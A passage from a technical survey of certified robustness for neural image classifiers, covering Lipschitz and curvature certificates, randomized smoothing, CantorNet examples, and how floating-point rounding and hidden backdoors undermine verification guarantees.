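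Extra images helped more than extra parameters did. Without the extra images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at distance 0.14. A version trained for distance 1 reached 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that distance. Hu and colleagues emphasize that the second certified accuracy is 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks, but the network they compare it with had only 51 million parameters. At distance 0.14, BRONet had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy with 86 million parameters and extra images.

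All these certificates assume exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives counterexamples to certificates of this kind when the network runs with ordinary rounding. Randomized smoothing also gives scores with a known Lipschitz constant, by adding noise instead of restricting the weights.

### Certificates from curvature

A Lipschitz certificate assumes that the margin may fall at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. If the slope at x is small and can change only slowly, a larger certificate is possible. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, assume that the slope of the margin changes by at most K per unit of distance. If the margin at x is m and its slope has size G, then at distance t the margin is at least

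m − Gt − Kt²/2.

The certificate is the distance at which this expression reaches zero:

t = (√(G² + 2Km) − G) / K.

With more than two classes, one calculates this for each competing class and takes the smallest result. Entesari and colleagues compute a bound on K layer by layer and prove that the certificate is at least as large as the Lipschitz one if K is small enough.

Suppose the label is A inside a circle of radius 1 and the margin is 1 − x₁² − x₂². Then K is 2, and at a point inside the circle at distance a from the centre, m is 1 − a² and G is 2a. The formula gives 1 − a, which is the exact distance to the boundary. The margin's steepest slope inside the circle is 2, so the Lipschitz certificate at the centre is 0.5, half the true distance.

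Limited curvature can also guarantee that a counterexample exists. The margin at distance t in the steepest downhill direction is at most m − Gt + Kt²/2, so the label must change if this bound becomes negative. At a = 0.9, the radius is therefore at most 0.113, compared with a true value of 0.1. At the centre, where the slope is zero, the bound gives no upper limit on the radius.

These formulas need a finite K, which ReLU networks generally lack because their slope can jump. As K grows, the certificate shrinks towards zero, so a correct calculation for such a network gives no guarantee. Measuring curvature only at sample points can give a false guarantee, because a ReLU network has zero curvature at almost every point. Setting K to zero reduces the formula to m/G, which gives 0.25 at CantorNet's test point, the same overestimate that CLEVER can produce.

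A smooth score can have a fractal boundary, such as the Cantor boundary described earlier. In a gap of half-length h, let the score at distance t from the centre be (h² − t²)²/(8h²) for label A and −(h² − t²)²/(8h²) for label B. On the Cantor set itself, let the score be zero. The score's slope then changes by at most 1 per unit of distance across the whole interval. At the centre of each gap, the slope is zero and the margin is h²/8, so the curvature certificate is h/2, which is half the true radius.

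### Following the slope to the boundary

The score in the last example has zero slope at every boundary point. This is unavoidable because if a smooth score has a non-zero slope at a boundary point, the boundary near that point is a smooth surface. So at a corner or on a fractal, either the score isn't smooth or its slope is zero. Curvature certificates still work if the slope is zero, but methods that use the slope to estimate the distance to the boundary may not.

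*On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) estimates the distance from an input x to the boundary by moving from x in the direction in which the score approaches zero fastest and recording the distance t at which the score reaches zero. For a signed distance score, t is exact wherever the slope exists. For other scores, this path may miss the nearest boundary point, so t can be too large. The paper proves that for any ρ above √2 and up to 2, there is a width σ such that t is at most ρ times the true distance for every input within σ of the boundary. So if ε is below σ and t is above ρε, the label is constant within ε of x.

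Their proof assumes that:

- the score is infinitely smooth;
- the score is positive outside some ball, which keeps the boundary bounded;
- the slope is not zero anywhere on the boundary.

The lower bound for σ depends on the smallest slope near the boundary divided by the largest curvature. Calculating the best value would require knowing every point where the slope vanishes, so σ was estimated from experiments instead. Guarantees based on this estimate are not proven, even if attacks fail to break them.

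The theorem gives no guarantee at a corner. With the score max(x₁, x₂), a point (−u, −u) has two nearest boundary points, (0, −u) and (−u, 0), however small u is. The proof requires a single nearest point throughout the tube, so no positive σ satisfies it. The walk can also fail to find the boundary. From (1, 0.9), it goes straight left, where the score never falls below 0.9, even though the corner is only 1.35 away. A failed search is therefore not evidence of a large radius. The smooth score of the Cantor boundary fails the slope condition at every boundary point, so the theorem gives no usable σ there either.

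The method gives a wrong answer on CantorNet if one ignores its assumptions. From (1/2, 3/4), the walk goes straight up, as PGD does, and the score reaches zero at the top edge of the square, 0.25 away, although the label doesn't change there. With ρ = 1.45, the rule would certify a radius of about 0.172, which is larger than the true Euclidean radius of 0.1667 at k = 10.

Brau and colleagues argue that the smoothness condition isn't restrictive in practice, because one can regard a network as a rounded version of a smooth function. Slightly rounding the corners of CantorNet's ReLUs would meet the condition and barely change the walk. But a point midway between a dent's two walls would still have two nearest boundary points, so σ would have to be less than 0.00002 at k = 10, and the theorem would apply only to claims about distances smaller than that.

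## What does randomized smoothing certify?

Randomized smoothing certifies a smoothed classifier, not the original network. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the original network, called the base classifier, predicts most often under random noise, and its decision boundary can be much simpler than the network's.

For a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the label c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c),

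where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first robustness guarantee for such classifiers, and Li and colleagues improved it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the best possible one. Suppose the most likely label has a probability of at least pA, and every other label has a probability of at most pB. The label of g then stays the same for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

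R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With two classes, pB is 1 − pA, so the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

In the linear example, the point (2, 1) is at distance 1 from the boundary. If σ is 0.5, a noisy copy crosses the boundary only when the noise toward the boundary exceeds two standard deviations, so 97.7% of copies keep the label A. Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2, which gives R = 0.5 · 2 = 1, the exact radius. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing any two-class linear classifier leaves its labels unchanged and that the formula gives the true distance to the boundary.

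### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

Suppose there are two classes, and the base classifier's region for label A has probability pA when the noise is centred at x. The proof asks how small that probability can become when the centre moves by δ. At any point z, the density of the shifted noise divided by the density of the original noise is

exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. Among regions with the same initial probability, the one that loses the most is therefore the half-space of points furthest in the opposite direction, whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Any other such region replaces part of this half-space with points beyond the boundary, where the ratio is higher, so it has at least as much probability after the shift.

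The half-space extends σΦ⁻¹(pA) beyond x in the direction of δ. It extends only σΦ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖ beyond x + δ, so its probability under noise centered there is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). This is above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA). With more classes, the same argument bounds a competing label's probability by Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ), and the two bounds are equal when ‖δ‖ = R.

The argument does not depend on the shape of the base classifier's decision boundary. The regions only need to be measurable, so that they have probabilities. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) states the comparison for every measurable set.

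R is the largest radius that can be certified from pA and pB alone, because for any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same probabilities whose smoothed label changes. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) derives similar certificates for other kinds of noise and shows that they can be enlarged by knowing more about the base classifier, for example that it is a decision tree.

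For a particular base classifier, the certificate can still be far below the true radius. Suppose the labels A and B alternate in parallel stripes of width σ. At the centre of a stripe, the stripe's label gets only 50.46% of the vote, so the certificate is about 0.011σ. By symmetry, smoothing does not move the edges of the stripes, so the true radius is 0.5σ, more than 40 times the certificate.

### The smoothed boundary

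The smoothed classifier's score for a label is the integral of the Gaussian density centred at x over the region where the base classifier assigns that label. Moving x shifts the density but not the region. The density is infinitely differentiable, so the score is too, however irregular the region. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, write this averaging as a convolution of the base classifier with the noise.

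Smoothing also gives a score with a known Lipschitz constant. If p(x) is the probability of label A, the score σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. With two classes, this score is zero on the smoothed boundary, so the smoothing certificate is a Lipschitz certificate with L = 1.

With two classes, the smoothed boundary cannot be fractal, because the averaged score equals a convergent power series around every point. The set where such a function equals 1/2 consists of smooth pieces, finitely many in any bounded region, unless the function is 1/2 everywhere. Averaging two labels never produces that constant function. The boundary can still have corners where pieces meet. For the fat Cantor boundary, half of all inputs had a radius of zero before smoothing, but after smoothing with any σ, only finitely many points in the interval do.

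Smoothing also removes the exceptions from the rational-number classifier. Adding Gaussian noise to any number gives an irrational number with probability 1, so the labels of the rational numbers don't affect the vote. The smoothed classifier returns "+" for positive numbers and "−" for negative ones. The winning probability at x is Φ(|x|/σ), so the certified radius is |x|, the exact distance to zero. At √2, smoothing raises the radius from 0 to 1.41.

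### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. Compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on pA. This is the value of pA at which a count at least this high would have a probability of exactly α, the permitted failure probability.
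4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because a label can be the most common in the first step by chance, and counting the same copies again would then overstate its share.

If all 100,000 copies agree and α is 0.001, the lower bound p satisfies p^100,000 = 0.001, so p is about 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.81σ. This is the largest radius the procedure can return, even for a base classifier that gives every input the same label. A million agreeing copies would raise it only to 4.35σ.

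The failure probability α concerns the algorithm's random draws. Each run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. A valid radius covers every point closer than that distance, including rare perturbations. A bound on the vote share is enough for this guarantee because the smoothed classifier uses that share as its score. Testing the base network by sampling gives no such guarantee, since a counterexample could still exist even if a million samples agree.

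Over 10,000 inputs, the procedure could return about ten false certificates. Setting α to 10^(−7) for each input ensures that all 10,000 certificates are correct with 99.9% probability, and lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

Predicting a label also takes sampling, though far less than certifying one. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples each and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who moves an input almost as far as its true radius can make the vote nearly even, which can force the procedure to abstain often even though the label of g has not changed.

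The theorem also requires counting every noisy copy. Khilji and colleagues examine systems that discard some copies, such as those the network classifies with low confidence, and calculate the vote among the rest. In their one-dimensional example, the noise has σ = 1, the label depends on the sign of the noisy number, and the system keeps only numbers below −1 or above 1. At −0.1, the negative label wins 57.6% of the remaining votes, which the formula converts to a radius of 0.19. But the winning label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Dividing each label's votes by the total number of copies, including the discarded ones, gives shares of 18.4% and 13.6% and the correct radius of 0.1.

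### The CantorNet test case

The table, calculated from exact probabilities, shows what smoothing with σ = 0.1 does at the test point (1/2, 3/4). Some noisy copies of this point fall above the unit square, where the network's formula gives the label outset.

| k | Noisy copies labelled outset | Certified ℓ2 radius, smoothed | True ℓ2 radius, base network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0% | 0.156 | 0.185 |
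| 5 | 3.5% | 0.181 | 0.169 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.233 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 0.63% | 0.250 | 0.167 |

The certificate grows as the base network's boundary becomes more ragged, because the dents increase in number but take up less total area. At k = 20, only about one noisy copy in 15,000 lands in a dent. Nearly all the other copies that fall outside the square lie above its top edge, so the smoothed boundary near the test point is almost exactly the line y = 1, which is 0.25 away. A run with 100,000 samples would typically certify a radius of about 0.245.

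The base network changes its label at a distance of 0.167, well inside the certified ball. This doesn't contradict the certificate, which applies to the smoothed classifier and gives no guarantee if the base network is deployed instead.

The original claim concerned all points within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2. These points form a square whose corners are a Euclidean distance of 0.283 from its centre, so a Euclidean radius of 0.25 doesn't prove the claim. It guarantees only an ℓ∞ distance of 0.25/√2, or 0.177.

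One remedy is to move any noisy copy that leaves the unit square back to its edge before running the network. The theorem still applies because this step counts as part of the base classifier. At k = 20, only the dents then produce outset votes, and the certified radius rises to about 0.38, or 0.27 in ℓ∞. This proves the claim for the smoothed classifier. The claim is still false for the base network, where (0.3, 0.9) is a counterexample.

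### Repairing errors or removing correct regions

Smoothing improves a classifier only where the labels it changes were wrong. The rational-number classifier's exceptions were errors, and smoothing corrected them. If CantorNet's dents are correct, smoothing replaces correct labels with wrong ones and certifies those. For example, at k = 20, the base network labels the point (0.3, 0.9) as outset. About 84% of the point's noisy copies land in the inset, so the smoothed classifier returns inset, with a certified radius of 0.1.

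The loss of accuracy depends on the size of the regions that disappear. Suppose the dents are correct, σ is 0.1, and noisy copies stay within the square. At k = 2, each dent is 0.22 wide at mid-height, and the smoothed classifier still returns outset at its centre. At k = 3, the dents are 0.074 wide and all four disappear, which adds errors on 14.8% of the square. At k = 20, losing every dent adds errors on only 0.015% of the square.

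With two classes, smoothing can shrink a convex region but cannot enlarge it. A flat surface separates any point outside the region from the region itself, so at most half of the noisy copies of that point can land inside, too few to win the majority vote. The region can shrink a lot in high dimensions because the noise vectors are long. For an image with 3,072 numbers, their typical length is about 55σ, or 13.9 if σ is 0.25. At that noise level, a ball with a radius below 13.9 disappears, and one with a radius of 20 shrinks to about 14.4. Real decision regions are unlikely to be balls, however, and a half-space does not shrink at all.

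Pal and Sulam find that a smoothed classifier can make more errors where the true class changes rapidly across the input space, and that more noise makes this worse. They also find that training the base classifier on noisy inputs, the usual preparation for smoothing, can reduce errors when the regions of a class are close together. When the regions are far apart, this training shrinks each of them further and only adds errors. Their experiments suggest that in MNIST and CIFAR-10 these regions are close together. Accuracy on both datasets improved further when training and smoothing used different noise levels.

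Inputs near a competing class are the most at risk. *Average Certified Radius Is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that training methods designed to raise the average certified radius consistently made models less robust on hard inputs. The average can rise even when the radii of hard inputs shrink, if easy inputs gain very large radii.

### Small changes to every pixel

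Gaussian smoothing gives weak guarantees when an attacker can change every coordinate a little. Changing d coordinates by ε each produces a perturbation of Euclidean length ε√d, so a certified Euclidean radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0013. This is a third of one level on the usual 256-level brightness scale, so the certificate doesn't cover a change of one level in every pixel.

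Larger images can tolerate more noise, which in principle helps certification. Cohen and colleagues point out that an image of 224 by 224 pixels is still recognizable at noise levels that ruin one of 56 by 56. Averaging 4 by 4 blocks of pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four, so σ could be four times larger, but experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly use the same range of σ, from 0.25 to 1.

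Uniform noise does worse, although it seems better suited to ℓ∞. If each coordinate receives noise between −γ and γ, Lee and colleagues' ℓ∞ certificate is 2γ(1 − (1.5 − pA)^(1/d)). Even when every noisy copy gets the same label, this is only about 1.39γ/d. For a CIFAR-10 image with γ = 1, where the noise can be as large as the whole brightness range, that is 0.00045, or about a ninth of a brightness level.

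### Accuracy on ImageNet

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, with a smoothed classifier whose accuracy was 67%. A radius of 1 required more noise, and the figures fell to 37% and 57%. No other certified defence had worked on ImageNet at the time.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary network usually performs badly on noisy images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without noise on CIFAR-10, using σ = 0.5. The smoothed classifier labelled 63.4% of test images correctly after training on noisy images, but only 8.4% after ordinary training. The second figure is below the 10% expected from random guessing because the procedure often abstained.

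Denoised smoothing avoids this problem by removing much of the noise before classification. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier, so the existing proof still applies. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, as the denoiser and applied it in a single step.

The denoised images still differ from clean ones, so Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues trained the classifier on the noise that misled it most (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025). On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 42.8% to 46.6%.

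The table shows ImageNet results from Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. Each certificate used 10,000 samples.

| Method | σ | Accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoising | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoising | 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
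| Dual smoothing | 0.5 or 1 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The first row drops to zero at radius 2 because even if all 10,000 samples agree, the certified radius is at most 3.2σ, or 1.6 for σ = 0.5. Dual smoothing chooses a noise level for each input. The theorem doesn't hold if that level changes inside the certified ball, so a second smoothed classifier chooses the level and certifies a radius within which it stays constant. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their failure probabilities add. Diffusion denoising with a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, though Sun and colleagues emphasize their gains over an earlier method with variable noise.

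With less noise, the figure at radius 0.5 is higher still. Wizwand's leaderboard *Certified Accuracy on ImageNet (val)* lists 70.6% for diffusion denoising with σ = 0.25, along with 80.4% accuracy. This may not be the record, since *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports beating diffusion-based methods by 5.3% on average across all radii, with about 1/85 of the inference computation. Comparisons between papers are rough because the tests often use few images. Hedayatnia and colleagues measured 62% for diffusion denoising on 100 images, so the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

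At larger radii, smoothing certifies far more images than networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant. LipNeXt, one such network, certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at distance 1, compared with 52.4% for smoothing with a diffusion denoiser. But LipNeXt needs only one evaluation per certificate, and its guarantee doesn't depend on random samples.

### Cheaper certificates

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 validation images this way would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), the standard method needs too many samples to be practical for large models that process both images and text.

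Voracek's 2024 method can stop sampling early without weakening the guarantee, because its confidence bounds remain valid whenever sampling stops. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, it reduced the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds, with almost the same certified accuracy.

Park and colleagues' method, RRISE, saves much more by training a second network to predict the result of the vote from the clean image. On a set of calibration images, they measure how far the network's predictions exceed lower bounds obtained by sampling. They then subtract a margin δ from its predictions, large enough to cover all but a chosen share of these errors. Certifying a new image takes a single evaluation, and certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of standard smoothing with a fixed number of samples.

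However, the stated confidence applies to an input drawn at random from the same distribution as the calibration images. For a particular input, the second network may overestimate the vote every time, and rerunning it would not correct the error. The guarantee doesn't cover an input that an attacker has already altered, because that input is not a random draw.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explicitly gives up the guarantee for each input but covers altered inputs. Its method, ProxC, approves or rejects an input after a single evaluation on a noisy copy. It limits how often, on average over future inputs, it approves a prediction that an attacker has changed. The limit was 5% in the paper's ImageNet experiment, and all the failures could fall on one class.

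At radius 0.14, ProxC approved 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for standard smoothing. It replaced 1,950 evaluations with one, although choosing the label still took 50. A second version, which runs the full procedure whenever the quick test rejects an image, approved 72.4%, or 2.3 percentage points more than standard smoothing. That difference matches the reported error rate, so the extra approvals appear to be images that the full procedure would have rejected.

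Lin and colleagues' argument doesn't support their claim that their method keeps the formal guarantee. They replace the network near the input with a linear approximation, use it to construct a simple distribution over the classes, and sample from that distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound then applies to the approximation, and the certified radius doesn't account for the approximation error. At CantorNet's test point, a linear approximation misses the dents. With k = 3 and σ = 0.1, it would put the smoothed boundary 0.25 away, but the smoothed label already changes at 0.24.

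The method's own results also point to a problem. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, Lin and colleagues report 81.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for a network with ordinary training. Certifying an image at that radius would require the network to label at least 84% of the image's noisy copies correctly. Direct sampling from a network trained the same way certified only 0.8% of images at that radius.

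## Does the guarantee hold for the program that runs?

The proofs in the previous sections treat a network as a function of real numbers. The program stores each number to a limited precision and rounds after almost every operation, so its decision boundary can differ slightly from the one in the proof. Machines also differ in how they round, so the same weights can produce slightly different boundaries on different machines.

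### Rounding and the order of additions

Neural networks commonly run in single precision, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, compared with 53 in double precision. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24 because the next larger number in the format is 2^24 + 2, so (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0, while (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use similar sums to show that the result depends on the order of the additions.

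A neuron may add up thousands of products, and different libraries and processors add them in different orders. The totals usually differ only in their last digits, but this difference can change the label if the two highest scores are almost equal.

Rounding also makes the scores irregular at very small scales. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, changed one input value of an image by up to a millionth. Every ReLU kept its state, so the exact scores would have changed linearly, but the computed scores fluctuated. Even a linear classifier can therefore have a computed boundary that is ragged at very small scales.

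### Labels that depend on the machine

According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), one program running the same image classifier on 75 x86 platforms produced up to 26 different versions of the output. *iNNformant* (2021) describes images so close to the boundary that the predicted label reveals which type of processor ran the network. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) reports creating such images by adjusting an image until two platforms give it different labels.

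On a GPU, the order of additions can change even between runs on the same machine, because many parallel threads add to a shared total as they finish. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) studied this with a linear classifier that adds 1,000 products. At a point exactly on the boundary, where the sum should be zero, changing the order shifted the result by up to 3 · 10^(−9). In a thousand ordinary runs, the result shifted by up to 0.9 · 10^(−9). Once the point was 2.4 · 10^(−9) from the boundary, none of the orders they tried changed its label.

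These shifts are surprisingly large for the reported double precision. For inputs of about unit size, the worst possible rounding error in such a sum is about 10^(−13). The inputs must have been at least 30,000 times larger, or some of the arithmetic less precise, so the distance of 2.4 · 10^(−9) is not a general safety margin.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues could also influence the order from outside by running matrix multiplications on the same GPU. For points close enough to the boundary, a well-chosen matrix size made the linear classifier output the label they wanted at least 82.7% of the time.

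They then tested 100 trained copies of a graph neural network, which classifies linked items, on 500 items each. They report that the order of additions lowered accuracy by up to 4.6%, but their table shows smaller drops. The background workload reduced the number of correctly classified items by at most 13 of the 500, or 2.6 percentage points, and the worst order an optimizer could construct reduced it by 19. Both losses occurred on inputs that an attack or noise had already altered. On unaltered inputs, the workload reduced the number by two, and 10,000 ordinary runs left the average accuracy unchanged.

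Some GPU programs give the same results on every run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a language model gave identical results in ten runs on each of seven GPU models. The results differed only between GPUs of different architectures.

### False certificates

Jin and colleagues looked for counterexamples inside certified radii. Their attack finds the direction of the nearest decision boundary, moves that way to the edge of the certified ball, and tries many neighbouring floating-point inputs there. The table shows how often it succeeded. The weak test measures the perturbation's length with ordinary rounding, which may understate it, while the strong test uses a guaranteed upper bound.

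| Classifier | Source of the certificate | Success, weak test | Success, strong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | Exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | Exact formula | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron | β-CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons | Mixed-integer programming | 15.8% | not tested |

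The violations are often tiny. For one MNIST image with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the counterexample was at a distance of 333.6087764918924. An attacker gains almost nothing from such an error. But the error grows with the size of the numbers and the number of operations, and it reached about 1,000 for inputs in the billions. Subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius is therefore not a safe fix.

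Jin and colleagues instead propose rounded interval arithmetic. It replaces each number in the calculation with an interval, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and returns the lower end of the final interval as the radius. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

That remedy corrects the calculation of the certificate, but the network still rounds when it runs. Murray attacked a formally verified Lipschitz certifier that avoids rounding errors by using exact fractions. With the networks running in single precision, Murray still found false certificates on all three image networks tested, at radii between about 4 · 10^(−8) and 2 · 10^(−6). A search found no false certificates at the radii normally used for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3.

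An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in single precision, adding such a large number rounds away the last digits of the small ones. The network's accuracy barely changed, at 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images at distance 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

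### Proofs that allow for rounding

A rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, because two inputs can be extremely close and still round to outputs that are a fixed amount apart. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the exact network and bounds the rounding errors separately. An input x is certified at distance ε if

computed margin at x > Lε + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input in the ball.

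On MNIST, this lowered certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though comparing the network with a double-precision run of itself tightened the error bounds and raised it to 27.52%. A version of ERAN, a verifier that uses bound propagation, fell from 41.26% to 3.00% on the same CIFAR-10 network, even though Murray had deliberately undercounted its rounding errors. In half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits, neither method certified anything.

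Szász and colleagues show that the order of additions matters for proofs as well. They hid a backdoor in an MNIST network, using a neuron that adds 512 ones, then a very large number, then its negative. The sum is 512 in that order, but if the large number comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the sum is 0, which makes the network change its labels. Eight verifiers, in ten configurations, all missed this backdoor. They also missed another that responds to the precision of the arithmetic and cut accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. The order-dependent backdoor never activated in the eight environments tested, but a sound verifier should still have allowed for it.

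Interval arithmetic is sound here if it follows the exact order of operations in the deployed program. Szász and colleagues expect practical verifiers to need assumptions this detailed. Murray's error bound holds for any order of additions, although the machine-checked proof covers only one order. It doesn't cover fused operations or special hardware routines.

Some tools verify the network's program code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares several of them on 912 problems. ESBMC in its basic setup gave no wrong answers but settled only 162. CBMC's best configuration settled 375 correctly and got 69 wrong.

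The verification competition also has to decide what counts as a counterexample. In 2026, it ran every proposed counterexample on a fixed version of a reference program. Ladner and colleagues say this makes the scoring reproducible, but they acknowledge that no definition for borderline cases is independent of the implementation.

Integer networks avoid one source of variation, since integer sums are exact in any order unless they overflow. But converting results between layers can still involve rounding. *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) found that an 8-bit image classifier gave different outputs on an x86 and an ARM processor, and that restricting its scaling factors to powers of two made the agreement worse.

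### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify the rounded program itself, because its theorem holds for any base classifier. The theorem also covers a program that gives random answers, provided that its runs are independent. However, the guarantee can fail at the step that adds the noise.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) describes a classifier that takes one number x, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and checks whether the result is exactly x. In real arithmetic it always is. In floating point, essentially all noisy copies of 210/255 pass the check, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 do, so the smoothed classifier gives the two points different labels. The standard procedure nevertheless certifies a radius of at least 1.26 around 210/255, which includes 0, only 0.82 away.

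The smoothing theorem relies on nearby inputs sharing many noisy copies, but adding noise in floating-point arithmetic leaves traces of the original input in the last digits of each copy. Voráček and Hein estimate that a typical CIFAR-10 image shares fewer than one in a million of its noisy copies with some other image that differs from it by at most two brightness levels in each pixel value.

Their remedy rounds each noisy value to a whole brightness level. The probability of each level follows from the normal distribution, so the program can draw the levels directly from random integers without adding noise in floating point. On CIFAR-10 this took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82, and certified accuracy hardly changed. The tested networks had evidently not used the last digits of the noisy values, but only the corrected procedure ensures that no network can.

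Jin and colleagues also report successful attacks on up to 21% of smoothing certificates, but rounding probably explains few of them. The rate was 21% when each vote used only 100 noisy copies, and it fell to 4.8% with 10,000. The attack tried 1,000 nearby inputs per image and counted any change of label as a success, so chance variation in the vote could have produced many of the successes.

### Where CantorNet's geometry ends

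Each copy of A in CantorNet triples an error in x. For x between 1/2 and 1, storing x in single precision can move it by up to 2^(−25). After 16 copies, this error can grow to 3^16 · 2^(−25), or about 1.3, which is more than the range of A^(k). So from about k = 16, the computed label of a point in a dent depends on how x rounds. In double precision, this happens from about k = 34.

The table shows the step-by-step calculation in single precision for the counterexample (0.3, 0.9) from the CantorNet test case. Some processors round 3x before subtracting 2, while others use a fused operation that rounds only once. The point is in the outset when A^(k)(0.3) is below 0.8.

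| k | Exact A^(k)(0.3) | Rounding each operation | Fused operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.7008 | 0.7007 |
| 15 | 0.1 | 0.303 | 0.271 |
| 19 | 0.1 | 0.479 | 1 |
| 21 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

At k = 19, the two kinds of processor give the point different labels. From k = 21 on, both label it inset, but the exact network gives it a different label. In double precision, the label becomes wrong at k = 36 with fused operations and at k = 37 without them.

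A dent narrower than the spacing of floating-point numbers can fall between them, in which case it exists only in the mathematical function. Single-precision numbers above 1/2 are about 6 · 10^(−8) apart, and at k = 17 a dent is 2.3 · 10^(−8) wide even at its mouth, so most of these dents contain no input the program can receive. Rounding doesn't affect the true claim at distance 0.1, because every copy of A outputs exactly 0 or 1 throughout that ball.

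### Images form a grid

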